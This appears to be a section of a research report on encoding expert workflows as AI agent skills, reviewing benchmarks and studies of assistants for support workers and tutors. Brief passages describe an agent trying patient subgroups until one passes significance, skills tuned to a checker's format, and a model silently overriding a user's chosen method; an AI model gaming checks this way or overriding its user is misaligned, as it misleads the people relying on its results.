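The Siemens agent combines code, guidance and retrieved examples. An expert's knowledge can also go into an agent skill (a packaged set of instructions for one kind of task) or an interface that guides the user.

| Form | What it can enforce | How it typically fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules as code | The same check on every run, with a stop if the check fails | A column name changes, or the code applies a wrong rule every time |
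| Guidance in the prompt | Nothing for certain, though models usually follow it | The model overlooks or misinterprets an instruction |
| Retrieved examples | Nothing, since they only provide patterns to copy | The search finds a similar case that used a different definition |
| Agent skill | Whatever its scripts and the surrounding software enforce | The agent doesn't load it, or loads it for the wrong task |
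| Guided interface | An answer to each required question before the work continues | The user answers wrongly, or none of the options fits |

Code is the strictest way to build expert practice into a system. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of agent skills, point out that code gives the same output for the same input, so builders can test it like any other software. But strict rules need a way to handle exceptions. A rule that stops the analysis whenever a join adds rows would catch the clinics' repeated messages, but it would also stop an analyst who wanted one row per message.

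Written guidance is more flexible but less dependable. In an example from Anthropic, an agent preparing a regional sales report fails to exclude test accounts, even though its instructions include that rule. Anthropic suggests making the rule more prominent or wording it more strongly. If the rule has no exceptions, it would be safer to remove the accounts in the script that supplies the data.

Retrieved examples leave the agent with more to work out because it has to reconstruct the procedure each time from pieces of manuals, examples and logs (*Anything2Skill*, 2026). *Knowledge Activation* (2026) contrasts a retrieved paragraph about a process with an agent skill that lists the steps in order, known mistakes and prohibited actions.

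A guided interface presents the user with the expert's questions. According to Anthropic's *Lessons from building Claude Code* (2026), a skill can have the agent present multiple-choice questions when it needs information. The clinics could use this to ask, "Does a same-day cancellation count as missed?" The novice still has to know the answer or find someone who does.

How strict instructions should be depends on how much damage a deviation would do. Anthropic recommends an exact script for fragile work such as moving a database, and general instructions for work such as code review, where several approaches may be valid. *Agent Skill best practices*, the guide for Google's coding agent Gemini CLI, gives the same advice. Most analyses need both kinds of instruction. The clinics could specify exactly how to count appointments and leave the agent free to explore why one clinic has more missed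 appointments than another.

### The parts of an agent skill

Jiang and colleagues define an agent skill as S = (C, π, T, R). C is the condition for using it, π the procedure, T the condition for stopping, and R the interface through which an agent or another program calls it. For the clinics, the parts might look like this:

| Part | In the clinics' skill |
| --- | --- |
| Condition for using it (C) | Someone asks about missed appointments, and an appointment table is available |
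| Procedure (π) | Remove repeated messages, join the tables, count each appointment once, calculate the rates |
| Condition for stopping (T) | The totals match the clinics' own counts, or the agent has reported the mismatch |
| Interface (R) | A name, the table and period as inputs, and each rate as "x out of y" |

In practice, a skill is a folder. The Agent Skills *Specification*, which defines a format that several companies' agents use, requires one file with a name, a description and instructions. The folder can also contain scripts, reference documents and templates. The description has to cover what the skill does and when to use it, so it serves as the condition C. The format has no field for the stopping condition, so the author has to remember to include it in the instructions.

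Agents load each skill in stages to save room in the context window. At the start, they load only the name and description of every skill, about 100 tokens each. They load a skill's instructions when a task seems to match, and its other files only if needed. Two hundred skills would take up about 20,000 tokens at the start, or about 2% of a million-token window.

Good instructions don't help if a poor description keeps the agent from loading them. If the description of the clinics' skill mentions only "attendance", the agent may load the skill for a question about staff absences but not for one about no-shows. If the agent loads the skill for 80 percent of the requests that need it and then follows a given rule 95 percent of the time, it follows the rule in only 76 percent of those requests (0.8 × 0.95). Code that runs on every request doesn't depend on the agent loading the skill or following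 the rule.

Longer instructions don't necessarily help. The Agent Skills guide warns that an agent may have trouble finding the relevant part, or may follow instructions that don't apply. It suggests asking whether the agent would get the task wrong without each instruction. The most valuable instructions are often local facts that contradict a reasonable guess, for example that a customer table still includes people who closed their accounts.

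### What experts know but leave out

An author can only write down what experts reveal, and experts often use tacit knowledge, which they can't easily state. After years of practice, many steps become automatic, so experts no longer notice them.

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) measured how much surgeons leave out when they teach. Researchers filmed three experts teaching how to open an emergency airway through the neck, then compared what they taught with a full list of steps. On average, the experts left out 51 percent of the actions and 73 percent of the decisions. In later interviews, they described 44 percent of the steps unprompted and 66 percent after structured questions.

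Good questions therefore helped a lot, but the surgeons still left out a third of the steps. The true share may be higher, because the full list also came from surgeons and would not include a step that all of them overlooked.

Interviewing several experts should recover more of the steps. If each expert independently left out 34 percent of them, three together would miss only 0.34³, or about 4 percent. They would actually miss more, since the same steps probably become automatic for everyone. Siemens had one expert in each field, so nobody else could notice an omission.

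Ulan uulu and colleagues call the chart expert's design principles tacit, but the expert stated them in an interview. The expert's tacit knowledge is more likely what the agent still lacked, such as the ability to judge which designs belong on a chart.

*Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) describes ways to interview experts that go beyond asking "How do you do this?" The interviewer reads the manuals first, to avoid wasting the expert's time on basic definitions. The expert then describes a recent case, and they build a timeline of it together. After correcting the timeline, they go through it again step by step, and the interviewer asks what information the expert used at each point. The interviewer also asks about exceptions, such as a time when the expert's judgment differed from what the data suggested.

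One weather forecaster told researchers that she predicted when fog would lift by looking towards the city centre and counting how many floors of the buildings she could see. If the tenth floor was still hidden at 10 a.m., pilots would not take off until after lunch. Hoffman notes that such a rule was very useful but would hardly appear in an official procedure.

### Finding the missing rules in records of work

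Records of past work can show steps that experts would never think to mention. Suppose the clinics have kept 30 draft reports by novices and the versions a senior analyst sent out. In 12 of the 30, the analyst removed the most recent week of data. Staff often enter cancellations several days late, so the analyst may remove that week without thinking about it.

A person or a language model can compare each draft with its final version and propose a rule for each recurring change. The analyst then explains the reason for the rule and any exceptions, which is easier than recalling the rule unprompted. Finally, the builder tests the rule on reports that were not used to find it.

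Conversations are another good source, because experts use them to correct people and answer questions about particular cases. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, had a model extract guidance from tutoring conversations (covered in a later section). For technical support, *SkillForge* (2026) uses past tickets and the documents that support staff consulted to solve them. Agent Skills also recommends incident reports, review comments and a program's history of fixes.

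Some rules appear only in how existing software works. *PRAXIS* (2026) describes an agent that practises development tasks in a company's code to recover business rules and conventions that the programmers never documented.

OpenAI built a data-analysis agent for internal use, on a data platform with more than 3,500 users. According to VentureBeat, the agent draws on experts' descriptions of tables, on internal messages and documents, and on a memory of corrections from earlier conversations. A novice who uses it can therefore benefit from a correction someone else made months ago.

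Records of an expert's work omit steps such as a quick look at a chart, and they seldom include the reason for a change. If an analyst removed March from several reports because the phone system had failed that month, a model might wrongly infer that March should always be excluded. Records can also preserve an expert's bad habits.

Many companies now also have records of agents' work, and *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) studies how to turn them into new skills. These records can save an agent from rediscovering a procedure, but they won't contain an expert's judgment unless an expert corrected the agent.

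The builder also has to separate facts about the work from advice about the model. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) recommends retesting the advice whenever the model changes. A fact such as "Staff enter cancellations up to a week late" is still true with a new model, but advice such as "Repeat the date range at the end of the prompt" may no longer help.

### Whether experts work in a different order

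Many encoded workflows are numbered lists of steps, which assumes that order is an important part of what experts know. Valle Torre, Specht and Oertel (2026), in *What makes an Expert?*, tested a similar assumption by comparing 440 notebooks from one Kaggle data-science competition, in which entrants had to identify insincere questions on Quora. Users in Kaggle's two lowest tiers wrote 339 of the notebooks, and users in its top three wrote the other 101.

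Novices and experts moved between phases such as exploring, transforming and modelling in much the same order. When the researchers grouped notebooks by these movements, the groups had no detectable relation to expertise (p = 0.97). The overall shape of the notebooks did differ:

| Shape of notebook | Novices | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long and mostly linear | 44% | 25% |
| Shorter and more iterative | 51% | 67% |
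| Unusually large share of interpretation | 5% | 8% |

Experts' notebooks averaged 16.7 code cells and novices' 20.3. In the more iterative notebooks, people tended to return to the data or the model later instead of finishing each stage once. The difference in length and structure is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003), but the three groups overlap a great deal, and about half of the novices also had shorter, more iterative notebooks.

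The study used only the final version of each notebook. Experts may have deleted their failed attempts before publishing, which would make their work look shorter than it was. The labels are also loose, since saving results to a file counts as "reflection". Kaggle's tiers depend on votes as well as competition results, so tidy notebooks may have helped some people reach the higher tiers. The study covers a single competition with a set question, so it can't show how experts decide what to ask.

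### Writing a workflow that can go back

If the notebook result holds more widely, a fixed sequence of steps captures the part of the work that novices already do much as experts do, but it may leave out the decision to return to an earlier step. An agent that cleans, explores and models the data and reports the results, doing each exactly once, would follow the linear pattern that was more common among novices.

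Experience with agents also suggests caution about prescribing fixed steps. Atlan's *What OpenAI's Data Agent Reveals About Enterprise AI*, a summary by a software vendor, reports that rigid instructions led OpenAI's agent to take wrong approaches and that describing the goal worked better. Anthropic likewise advises authors to give Claude the information it needs but leave it room to adapt. Both are developers' accounts of their own products, without published measurements. Some steps still have to happen in order, because an analyst can't sensibly interpret a rate before removing duplicate appointments from the data used to calculate it.

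A workflow can keep the usual order and add conditions for returning to an earlier step. For the clinics, these might be:

| After this step | Check | If the check fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joining the tables | The number of appointments hasn't changed | Remove repeated messages and join again |
| Exploration | Every clinic has some missed appointments each month | Ask how the clinic without any records them |
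| Modelling | The estimate stays similar when any one clinic is left out | Examine that clinic's data before continuing |

The first check can be ordinary code. The other two can also start as code, but someone has to decide whether a clinic with no recorded missed appointments has bad records or had a good month. If the work still fails after being sent back twice, say, the agent should pass the problem to a person instead of trying more versions until one passes.

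The conditions should depend on problems with the data or method, not on whether the manager likes the answer. Suppose reminders have no effect, and an agent keeps trying different groups of patients until one gives a statistically significant result. With five independent attempts at the usual 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. The workflow should therefore fix the main comparison in advance and have the agent report every version it tried.

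## Whether encoded workflows improve the agent

Researchers can test an agent skill by giving the same agent the same tasks with and without the skill. This isolates the skill's effect better than the Siemens comparison, in which the two systems differed in more than the experts' rules. Several groups ran such tests in 2026, and their results range from large gains to none.

### SkillsBench

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the best-known test, *SkillsBench*, and have since updated it. In the latest version, 142 people submitted 400 tasks and reviewers accepted 87. Each task comes with files to work on, one or more skills, and a program that checks the result. The agent passes only if every check succeeds. The instructions never mention the skills, so the agent has to find and use them on its own. The skills must not contain answers or values from the task.

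The researchers tested 18 configurations, each of them a model combined with the software that runs it as an agent. Every configuration did every task three times with the skills and three times without, which makes 9,396 runs. These are the pass rates for four of the configurations, all using the same agent software, OpenHands:

| Model | Without skills | With skills | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
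| GPT-5.5 | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.7% | 54.1% | 8.4 |
| GLM 5.1 | 32.7% | 58.4% | 25.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.0% | 20.1% | 4.1 |
| **Average of all 18 configurations** | **33.9%** | **50.5%** | **16.6** |

Gains ranged from 4.1 to 25.7 points and varied with the software. Claude Opus 4.7 gained about 18 points in Anthropic's Claude Code and 11 in OpenHands.

One task is to identify river stations at risk of flooding. Without the skill, agents tried approaches such as simple thresholds and passed in 1.9 percent of runs. The skill specified the method US government hydrologists use, which fits a particular statistical distribution to streamflow records. With it, agents passed in 68.5 percent of runs. They could already write the code but had not chosen the right method.

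A team that installs a skill from a public collection will probably gain less than 16.6 points. Reviewers rejected tasks that agents could do without guidance, and the researchers chose skills from the top quarter for quality. The benchmark's skills average 10.1 on their 12-point quality scale, while public ones average 6.2. In some of the tasks with the largest gains, the skill also specified the exact file format or property that the checking program looked for. That helps if a client requires the format, but it makes the agent look better at the underlying work than it is.

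The first version, from February 2026, covered 84 tasks and seven configurations. The average gain was 16.2 points, ranging from 4.5 in software engineering to 51.9 in healthcare. The two averages are close but come from different versions of the test. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) compared the current 87 tasks with an earlier set of 86 and found 79 in common, some with changed instructions, skills or files.

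Skills also made some results worse. In the first version, pass rates fell on 16 of the 84 tasks, in one case by 39 points. The largest loss described in the latest version is 7.4 points, or four of 54 runs, which could easily be chance. When the researchers read the runs, they found that some agents had dropped a simple approach for a more complicated one in the skill, and others had used a tool they couldn't debug.

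### Skills that models write for themselves

If models could write skills themselves, experts would save time. The first version of SkillsBench had models write down the relevant procedure before starting each task, but pass rates fell by 1.3 points on average.

In the latest version, one session writes the skill and a new session uses it to do the task. The three configurations tested this way scored 8.1, 11.3 and 11.5 points lower than they did with no skill, although skills written or selected by people raised their scores by 18 to 25 points.

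These drops probably exaggerate how bad the models' instructions were. In 10 of the 12 runs that the researchers examined, the agent never opened the generated skill, so its instructions couldn't have caused a failure. In other runs, writing the skill left the agent too little room to finish the task. The examined runs were extreme cases, so they don't show how common either problem was.

An agent that does read a bad skill may follow it without question. In a task about the mass of a scanned object, the generated skill stated that the coordinates were in millimetres and converted them on that basis. The agent accepted this, and its answer was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The human-written skill warned against assuming millimetres. The researchers later changed the checking program to accept the millimetre reading as well, so the assumption may have been more reasonable than it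 seemed.

Model-written skills did better in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues, 2026), which tested two versions of each of 22 skills on 382 workplace tasks. People had adapted one version from public sources, and a model had drafted the other as a broader reference. On data scientists' tasks, GPT-5.4 passed 42 percent with no skill, 47 percent with the human-adapted version and 55 percent with the model-written one. Across 13 models and all the tasks, the better of the two versions added 2.8 points on average. That average is slightly inflated because the researchers picked the better version after seeing the scores.

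The two tests differ in many ways; for example, Belikova and colleagues' models answered in one go without tools. Still, their result suggests that having a human author does not guarantee a better skill. The human-written skills in SkillsBench, though, contained specific knowledge that the models lacked or failed to apply, such as the flood method.

Feedback from failed attempts can improve a skill. When Belikova and colleagues had a model revise the handmade skills once after examining such attempts, pass rates rose by another 3.7 to 6.7 points. But a revised skill may fit only the cases that led to the revision. In *SkillEvolBench*, Lei, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents deliberately incomplete skills, let them revise these over three related tasks, and then tested them on three harder ones. With revised skills, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 51.1 percent of the original tasks, compared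 with 37.8 percent without skills. On the harder tasks, it passed 38.9 percent with or without them. Complete records of past attempts often helped agents more than skills distilled from those records, probably because the skills left out details that mattered later.

### A test on data-science tasks

The most relevant experiment for data analysis is Huang's *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (July 2026). Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote one skill for each of four stages of analysis, with no human editing. Nine model configurations then did 56 tasks, 14 per stage, with and without the skills. Each configuration ran every task three times, and Huang counted a task as passed if at least two runs succeeded.

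| Stage | No skill | Full skill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data extraction (writing database queries) | 88.9% | 91.3% |
| Reporting | 97.6% | 99.2% |
| Data preparation | 57.1% | 50.8% |
| Statistical analysis | 29.4% | 28.6% |
| **All tasks** | **68.3%** | **67.5%** |

The skills made no detectable difference overall. Removing their worked examples, reference notes or both didn't help either. When Huang replaced each skill with instructions of the same length about setting up office supplies, the models passed 66.9 percent of the tasks, almost as many as with the data-science skills.

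Many of the tasks were too easy or too hard to show an effect. Without a skill, models passed 28 tasks more than 80 percent of the time and 11 tasks less than 30 percent of the time. On reporting tasks, even a perfect skill could have added only 2.4 points. The hardest tasks mostly required exact test statistics and effect sizes, which the models had to give without running code, so advice about which test to choose would not have been enough.

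That leaves 17 tasks of middling difficulty. If a skill added 5 points on each of these and nothing on the other 39, the overall average would rise by 1.5 points, too little for the experiment to detect. On the 17 tasks alone, the pass rate was 2.6 points lower with the full skills, but the true effect could be anything from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 5.

The experiment shows that putting general advice written by a model before every request is a poor default. It included no skills written by experts, so it can't show whether good ones would have helped. Its models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are also old. Current agents run code and check the output, which should make the statistical tasks much easier.

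### When general advice overrides the user

Data preparation was the only stage where the skills may have done real harm, and one case suggests how. The user asked the model to fill in missing ages with the median and missing ports with "Unknown". The skill's reference notes instead recommended forward-fill, which copies the value from the row above, for any numeric column with less than 30 percent of its values missing. The notes also put "UNKNOWN" in capitals.

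With the notes in the prompt, the model followed them instead of the user. When Huang removed the notes and kept the rest of the skill, the model did what the user had asked. Suppose the known ages are 20, 30 and 70, and the missing one comes just after the 20. The median is 30, but forward-fill gives 20. Both ages are plausible, so a user who didn't check the code would probably never notice that the method had changed.

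Adding a sentence that gave the user's instructions priority over the skill did not reliably fix the problem. It corrected 12 of the 23 results that the full skills had made wrong, but it also made 8 results wrong that had been correct both with and without the skill. In data preparation, the pass rate rose only from 50.8 to 51.6 percent.

Limiting the advice itself may work better, for example by writing "If the user hasn't chosen a method, ask" instead of a rule for all numeric columns. Skills can also clash with how a project already works. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) cites a benchmark of software projects in which skills brought limited gains and such clashes made some results worse.

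### Whether a skill can make up for a weaker model

Li, Chen and colleagues concluded from the first version of SkillsBench that skills can partly substitute for a larger model. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 27.7 percent of tasks with skills, while the larger Claude Opus 4.5 passed 22.0 percent without them. In *SkillForgeBench*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (October 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that skills mainly help the strongest models.

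GPT-5.5 generated 842 tasks from 842 published skills, and human experts reviewed the tasks. GPT-5.5 also judged each result against a list of criteria, usually about eight. The strict score counts a task only if the agent meets every criterion, and the loose score is the average share of criteria met.

| | Without the skill | With the skill | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict score, Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.7% | 40.9% | 19.2 |
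| Strict score, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.8% | 12.6% | 5.8 |
| Loose score, Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.8% | 85.7% | 5.9 |
| Loose score, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.3% | 70.0% | 5.7 |

Some of the disagreement disappears when the comparisons match. Comparing Haiku with skills to Opus without them is like comparing novices who have a model to experts who don't. When both models had skills, Opus 4.5 passed 45.3 percent of the tasks in SkillsBench, and its lead over Haiku grew from 11.0 points to 17.6. SkillForgeBench also has cases where a weaker model with skills beats a stronger one without them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached a strict score of 28.5 percent with skills, compared with 21.7 percent for Opus 4.8 without them.

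The strict score also magnifies small improvements by strong models. If an agent meets each of eight criteria independently with probability p, it meets all eight with probability p⁸. The skill raises both models' loose scores by about 6 points. Using those scores as p, Opus's strict score would rise 13 points, from 16 to 29 percent, while Haiku's would rise 3 points, from 3 to 6 percent. The models' actual strict scores both nearly doubled, so their relative gains were similar.

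SkillsBench also requires an agent to pass every check, so the scoring can't be the whole explanation. In its latest version, GLM 5.1 was 13 points behind Claude Opus 4.8 without skills and 4 points ahead with them. The rest is probably due to what the two benchmarks check. SkillsBench tests the final output, and a single missing method can decide whether it is right. SkillForgeBench uses criteria drawn from differences between runs with and without a skill, such as a prescribed report structure or correct use of technical terms. An agent has to get many small things right at once, and weaker models are more likely to miss some of them.

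The weakest models gained little in both benchmarks and in a third evaluation. In *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale*, Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues (2026), who work at Tessl, a company that runs a registry of skills, tested 19 configurations on about 1,000 tasks generated from 500 published skills. With skills, the average of the task-completion and skill-following scores rose by 5.5 points for the weakest model, Nemotron 3 Nano, and by up to 22.1 points for others.

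The researchers' figures only partly support their conclusion that skills narrow the gap between small and large models of the same family. Haiku 4.5 was 12.2 points behind Opus 4.8 without skills and 8.6 behind with them. GPT-5.4 mini's deficit against GPT-5.4 shrank only slightly, from 4.5 points to 3.7, and the gap between DeepSeek's two models grew from 0.7 to 2.7.

A cheaper model with a skill can still be better value. In the same evaluation, GLM 5.1 scored 91.1 with skills at about $0.89 per task, and Opus 4.8 scored 92.7 at $3.26. A mid-priced model may be enough if the skill supplies one method that the model would not have chosen, but a skill with a long list of requirements that must all be met calls for a stronger model. Even Opus 4.8 followed every prescribed step in only 27.7 percent of SkillForgeBench tasks, so steps that must never fail still belong in code.

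### Length, fit and what the model already knows

Very long skills seem to help least. In the latest version of SkillsBench, skills raised pass rates by 19.0 points for the shortest quarter of skill texts, 21.5 for the next quarter, 14.5 for longer ones and 0.7 for the longest. In the first version, the longest skills lowered pass rates by 2.9 points.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The group with the longest skills in the latest version has only five tasks, and nobody shortened those skills and reran the same tasks. The ranking of the other groups also changed between versions. According to the researchers' description of the set-up, the agents kept only about the latest 8,000 tokens of their work. Long instructions would take up much of that space but very little of a million-token window. Trimming a skill is still sensible, but there is no good evidence for a particular length.

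Whether a skill helps depends a good deal on how well it fits the task. Belikova and colleagues refined two versions of a skill for handling PDF files, one for project managers, who summarise the files, and one for data scientists, who extract data from them. The versions raised scores by 11.7 and 6.2 points in their own roles, but scores fell by 4.8 to 7.5 points when the researchers swapped them. At the clinics, a skill refined on the manager's monthly summaries might likewise be wrong for an analyst who needs every row.

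Skills that lay out a procedure also seem more useful than skills that offer principles. Shaposhnikov and colleagues measured how closely agents followed the practices in each skill. With the skills, scores rose by 38.1 points for media and file processing, where skills often prescribe exact steps, and by 19.0 points for data processing and analytics, where they mostly give general advice. Some gain was inevitable because the researchers took the scoring criteria from the skills. Agents usually completed the tasks even without the skills. Opus 4.8 scored 93.3 out of 100 for task completion without them and 97.5 with them.

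A skill helps most where the model's habits are out of date or differ from local practice, and adds little where the model already knows what to do. In one of Tessl's tests, an agent without the skill kept using a command that the software's makers had replaced, and the skill corrected this throughout. When the strongest models already score at least 95 percent without a skill, *Evolving to Match Capabilities* (2026) still counts the skill as useful if it helps a mid-level model.

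However, skills may help mainly by keeping the agent to a steady procedure rather than by adding new facts. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) compared pairs of runs and attributed 65.7 percent of the cases it classified to this steadier procedure and only 4.5 percent to missing knowledge. The proportions probably depend on where the skills come from. A skill distilled from an agent's own attempts can hardly contain a fact the agent never had, whereas an expert can add facts such as how a clinic records late cancellations.

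### Testing a team's own skill

A team can't tell from these averages whether its own skill works. In *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026), skills helped overall, but results were worse with the skill in 87 of 947 paired cases. A team can test its own skill with a smaller comparison of the same kind.

It should start by collecting tasks from real requests and writing down what counts as a pass. Some tasks should be ones where the agent ought to leave the skill alone or depart from its usual rule. For the clinics' skill on missed appointments, the set might include:

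| Kind of task | Example | What counts as a pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary use | Compare missed appointments with and without reminders in May | Each appointment counts once |
| Awkward data | The phone log has no appointment numbers | The agent reports that it can't match the rows |
| Different instructions | "Give me one row per message" | The table keeps the repeated messages |
| Outside the skill's purpose | Count staff absences in May | The agent doesn't load the skill |

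The person who writes the skill should see only about half of the tasks, so that the rest can be used to test whether the skill works on new cases. The revised skills in SkillEvolBench often did not work on them.

Next, the team runs every task with and without the skill, using the same model, software and files, and a new conversation each time. Three runs per task help separate a real change from ordinary variation. If the skill is long, a version with only its two or three most important sentences is also worth testing, in case those alone produce the full effect.

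The team then counts the tasks whose results changed. Suppose 30 tasks fit the skill, and adding it turns 8 failures into passes and 1 pass into a failure. If the skill made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4 percent of the time. With 4 improvements and 1 loss, the figure is 38 percent, so the team would need more tasks before drawing a conclusion.

For each failure, someone should check whether the agent loaded the skill, followed it and avoided anything it prohibits. *Skill-Use* (2026) scores agents on all three, and the best configuration scored 0.613 out of 1. If the agent never loaded the skill, the skill's description needs improving. Rerunning the task with the skill's text in the prompt shows whether the instructions would have helped. If the agent followed the instructions and still failed, they are probably wrong or don't suit the task.

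A skill that works well on its own subject can still make the agent worse overall if the agent also loads it for other tasks. Suppose 5 percent of the clinics' requests concern missed appointments. The agent loads the skill for 80 percent of these and gains 20 points on them, but it also loads the skill for 10 percent of all other requests and loses 10 points on those. Averaged over all requests, the gain is 0.05 × 0.8 × 20 = 0.8 points and the loss is 0.95 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.95 points, for a net loss of 0.15 points. Halving the mistaken loads, perhaps by adding "not for staff attendance" to the skill's description, would turn this into a net gain of about 0.3 points.

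## Whether encoded workflows help novices catch up

A better agent doesn't necessarily narrow the gap between novices and experts. In SkillsBench, Li and colleagues found that skills raised agents' scores in all 18 configurations, but the agents worked without users. If everyone at the clinics got a better agent, the senior analyst might gain as much as the new one. To learn whether encoded workflows help novices catch up, we need evidence from users with different levels of skill. The best such evidence comes from customer service and tutoring.

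### An assistant trained on the best workers' chats

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (*Generative AI at Work*, 2023) studied 5,172 support workers at a large business software company. The workers answer small-business owners' questions about topics such as payroll and taxes, in chats that last about 40 minutes. Starting in late 2020, the company gave some of them a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested replies and linked to internal documents. Workers could use, edit or ignore the suggestions.

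The assistant's developer trained it on past chats, labelled with how long each took and whether the worker solved the problem, and gave extra weight to chats by the best workers. This encodes expertise more loosely than the rules Siemens got from interviewing two experts. Nobody had to write down when a good support worker asks a clarifying question, because the chats contained thousands of examples.

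Because trainers were scarce, workers got the assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare each worker's change in performance with that of colleagues who were still waiting. Managers chose who went first, and the chosen workers already solved more problems per hour (2.0, compared with 1.7 for those who never got the assistant). Comparing changes removes a steady difference like this, and a small randomized pilot gave similar results.

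Workers solved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. The least skilled fifth solved 0.5 more per hour, a gain of 36 percent, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change. The researchers measured skill by a worker's speed, success rate and customer satisfaction over the three months before the assistant was introduced. They also plotted the raw results over time and found no strong sign that regression to the mean explained the pattern.

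New workers also gained more than experienced ones. Workers with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as those with more than six months' experience who didn't. They might not match experienced colleagues who also had the assistant, because workers who got it in their fifth month improved quickly too.

To test whether the assistant spread the best workers' habits, the researchers compared the wording of chats on a similarity scale where 1 means the same meaning. Without the assistant, the similarity between the most and least skilled workers' chats stayed around 0.55. With it, similarity rose to 0.61, and the less skilled workers' wording changed more. For comparison, a single worker's chats before and after getting the assistant had a similarity of about 0.67.

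Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this evidence "only suggestive", partly because customers' topics also affect the wording. If everyone sends the same suggested sentences, their chats will become more alike even if the sentences didn't come from the best workers. Workers who followed the suggestions more closely gained more (nearly 25 percent for the top fifth, 10 percent for the bottom fifth), but they may have differed in other ways.

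Nobody in the study used a language model that hadn't been trained on the company's chats. GPT-3 without that training would probably have been a poor support assistant in 2020, so the chats must have contributed a lot. But they contained facts about the product as well as good habits, and the study can't separate their effects.

### A gap that closes from both ends

The most skilled workers in that study became slightly worse at solving problems and satisfying customers. A randomized trial at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, found a larger loss (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI in Action*). The trial covered 5,940 support workers, all in their first year. For four weeks in early 2024, about half of them had an assistant, trained on the company's chats, that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it.

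On a five-point scale, customer ratings rose by 0.81 points for the fifth of workers with the lowest previous ratings and fell by 0.28 points for the fifth with the highest. The top group's customers also came back with the same problem slightly more often. Workers in the top group used the suggestions in only 18 percent of their chats, compared with 39 percent for the lowest group, so blind reliance probably doesn't explain the decline. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted the way the best workers handled several chats at once. After using it, these workers spent longer in other chats and took longer to reply.

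Some of this convergence may not be real. A gain of 0.81 points in one group looks surprisingly large when the average effect across all workers was only 0.04. The groups were based on just four weeks of ratings, and the researchers' equations adjust for daily changes common to everyone but not for each group drifting back towards the average.

If the experts' losses are real, though, the gap between novices and experts is not enough to judge an encoded workflow by, because the workflow may narrow the gap by making a company's best people worse.

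### Expert tutors' reasoning inside an assistant

Tutor CoPilot encodes expert practice more directly. It builds on research in which experienced teachers thought aloud about how they would respond to pupils' mistakes in mathematics. When a tutor in an online chat presses a button, GPT-4 suggests replies that follow different strategies, such as giving a hint or simplifying the question. The tutor can edit a reply, ask for another or choose a different strategy.

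Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Tutor CoPilot*, tested it in a randomized trial with 783 tutors and 1,013 pupils from a school district in the southern United States. The trial lasted about seven weeks. Pupils had to pass a short test at the end of each lesson to move on, and these were the results:

| Tutors | Pupils passing without Tutor CoPilot | Pupils passing with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
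| All | 62% | 66% |
| Lowest-rated third | 56% | 65% |
| Least experienced third | 61% | 68% |

Tutors used the assistant in only about 29 percent of the sessions where they had it. Actually using it raised the chance of passing by an estimated 14 percentage points. Tutors who had it also asked pupils to explain their thinking more often and gave less generic praise, as the expert teachers would recommend.

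Whether weaker tutors gained more than stronger ones is less certain. In the regression behind these figures, the effect was about 6 points larger for the lowest-rated third of tutors than for the highest-rated third, but the 95 percent range runs from −1 to 13. Wang and colleagues also point out that pupils of lower-rated tutors who had the assistant did at least as well as pupils of higher-rated tutors who didn't, but this again compares assisted novices with unassisted experts.

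The trial is good evidence that this assistant helps tutors. But the control group taught as usual, without a plain chatbot, so the trial can't show how much of the help came from the expert teachers' reasoning. Simply asking GPT-4 for a hint might have given tutors part of the same benefit.

### Guidance drawn from what tutors wrote

The tutoring study by Cho and colleagues comes closer to isolating the experts' contribution. It uses conversations in which a pupil makes a mistake, a novice tutor replies, and an expert later writes a better reply. The researchers gave 320 of these conversations to GPT-4o and asked it to extract the experts' thinking process. GPT-4o listed eight steps, such as acknowledging the pupil's effort, asking probing questions and encouraging another attempt.

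They then recruited people online who had never tutored mathematics and randomly assigned them to five groups. Four groups read some guidance and the fifth got none. All of them saw the same three examples of expert replies and then replied to five new mistakes. The analysis covers 456 people. GPT-4o scored their replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring, and the gap is the score of an expert's reply to the same mistake minus the novice's:

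| Guidance the novices read | Expert-novice gap | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.84 | 0.13 to 1.56 |
| Written by GPT-4o without seeing any conversations | 0.48 | −0.24 to 1.21 |
| Drawn from conversations, but limited to three steps | 0.46 | −0.25 to 1.18 |
| Three steps from interviews with expert tutors | 0.43 | −0.28 to 1.13 |
| Drawn from conversations, with any number of steps | −0.09 | −0.78 to 0.61 |

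The guidance in the last row was more effective than every other version, including the one based on the experts' own account. This is consistent with the surgeons' leaving out many of their steps when teaching. It also suggests that the conversations mattered, since GPT-4o's guidance was much less effective without them.

The eight-step version's advantage over the experts' account was mostly that its replies sounded more caring, with no detectable difference in usefulness. The experts' account lists encouragement as one option among many, while the eight-step version has the tutor begin with it. About 60 percent of the eight-step replies opened with something like "Good try". A novice can copy this immediately, but it is a small part of what an expert tutor knows.

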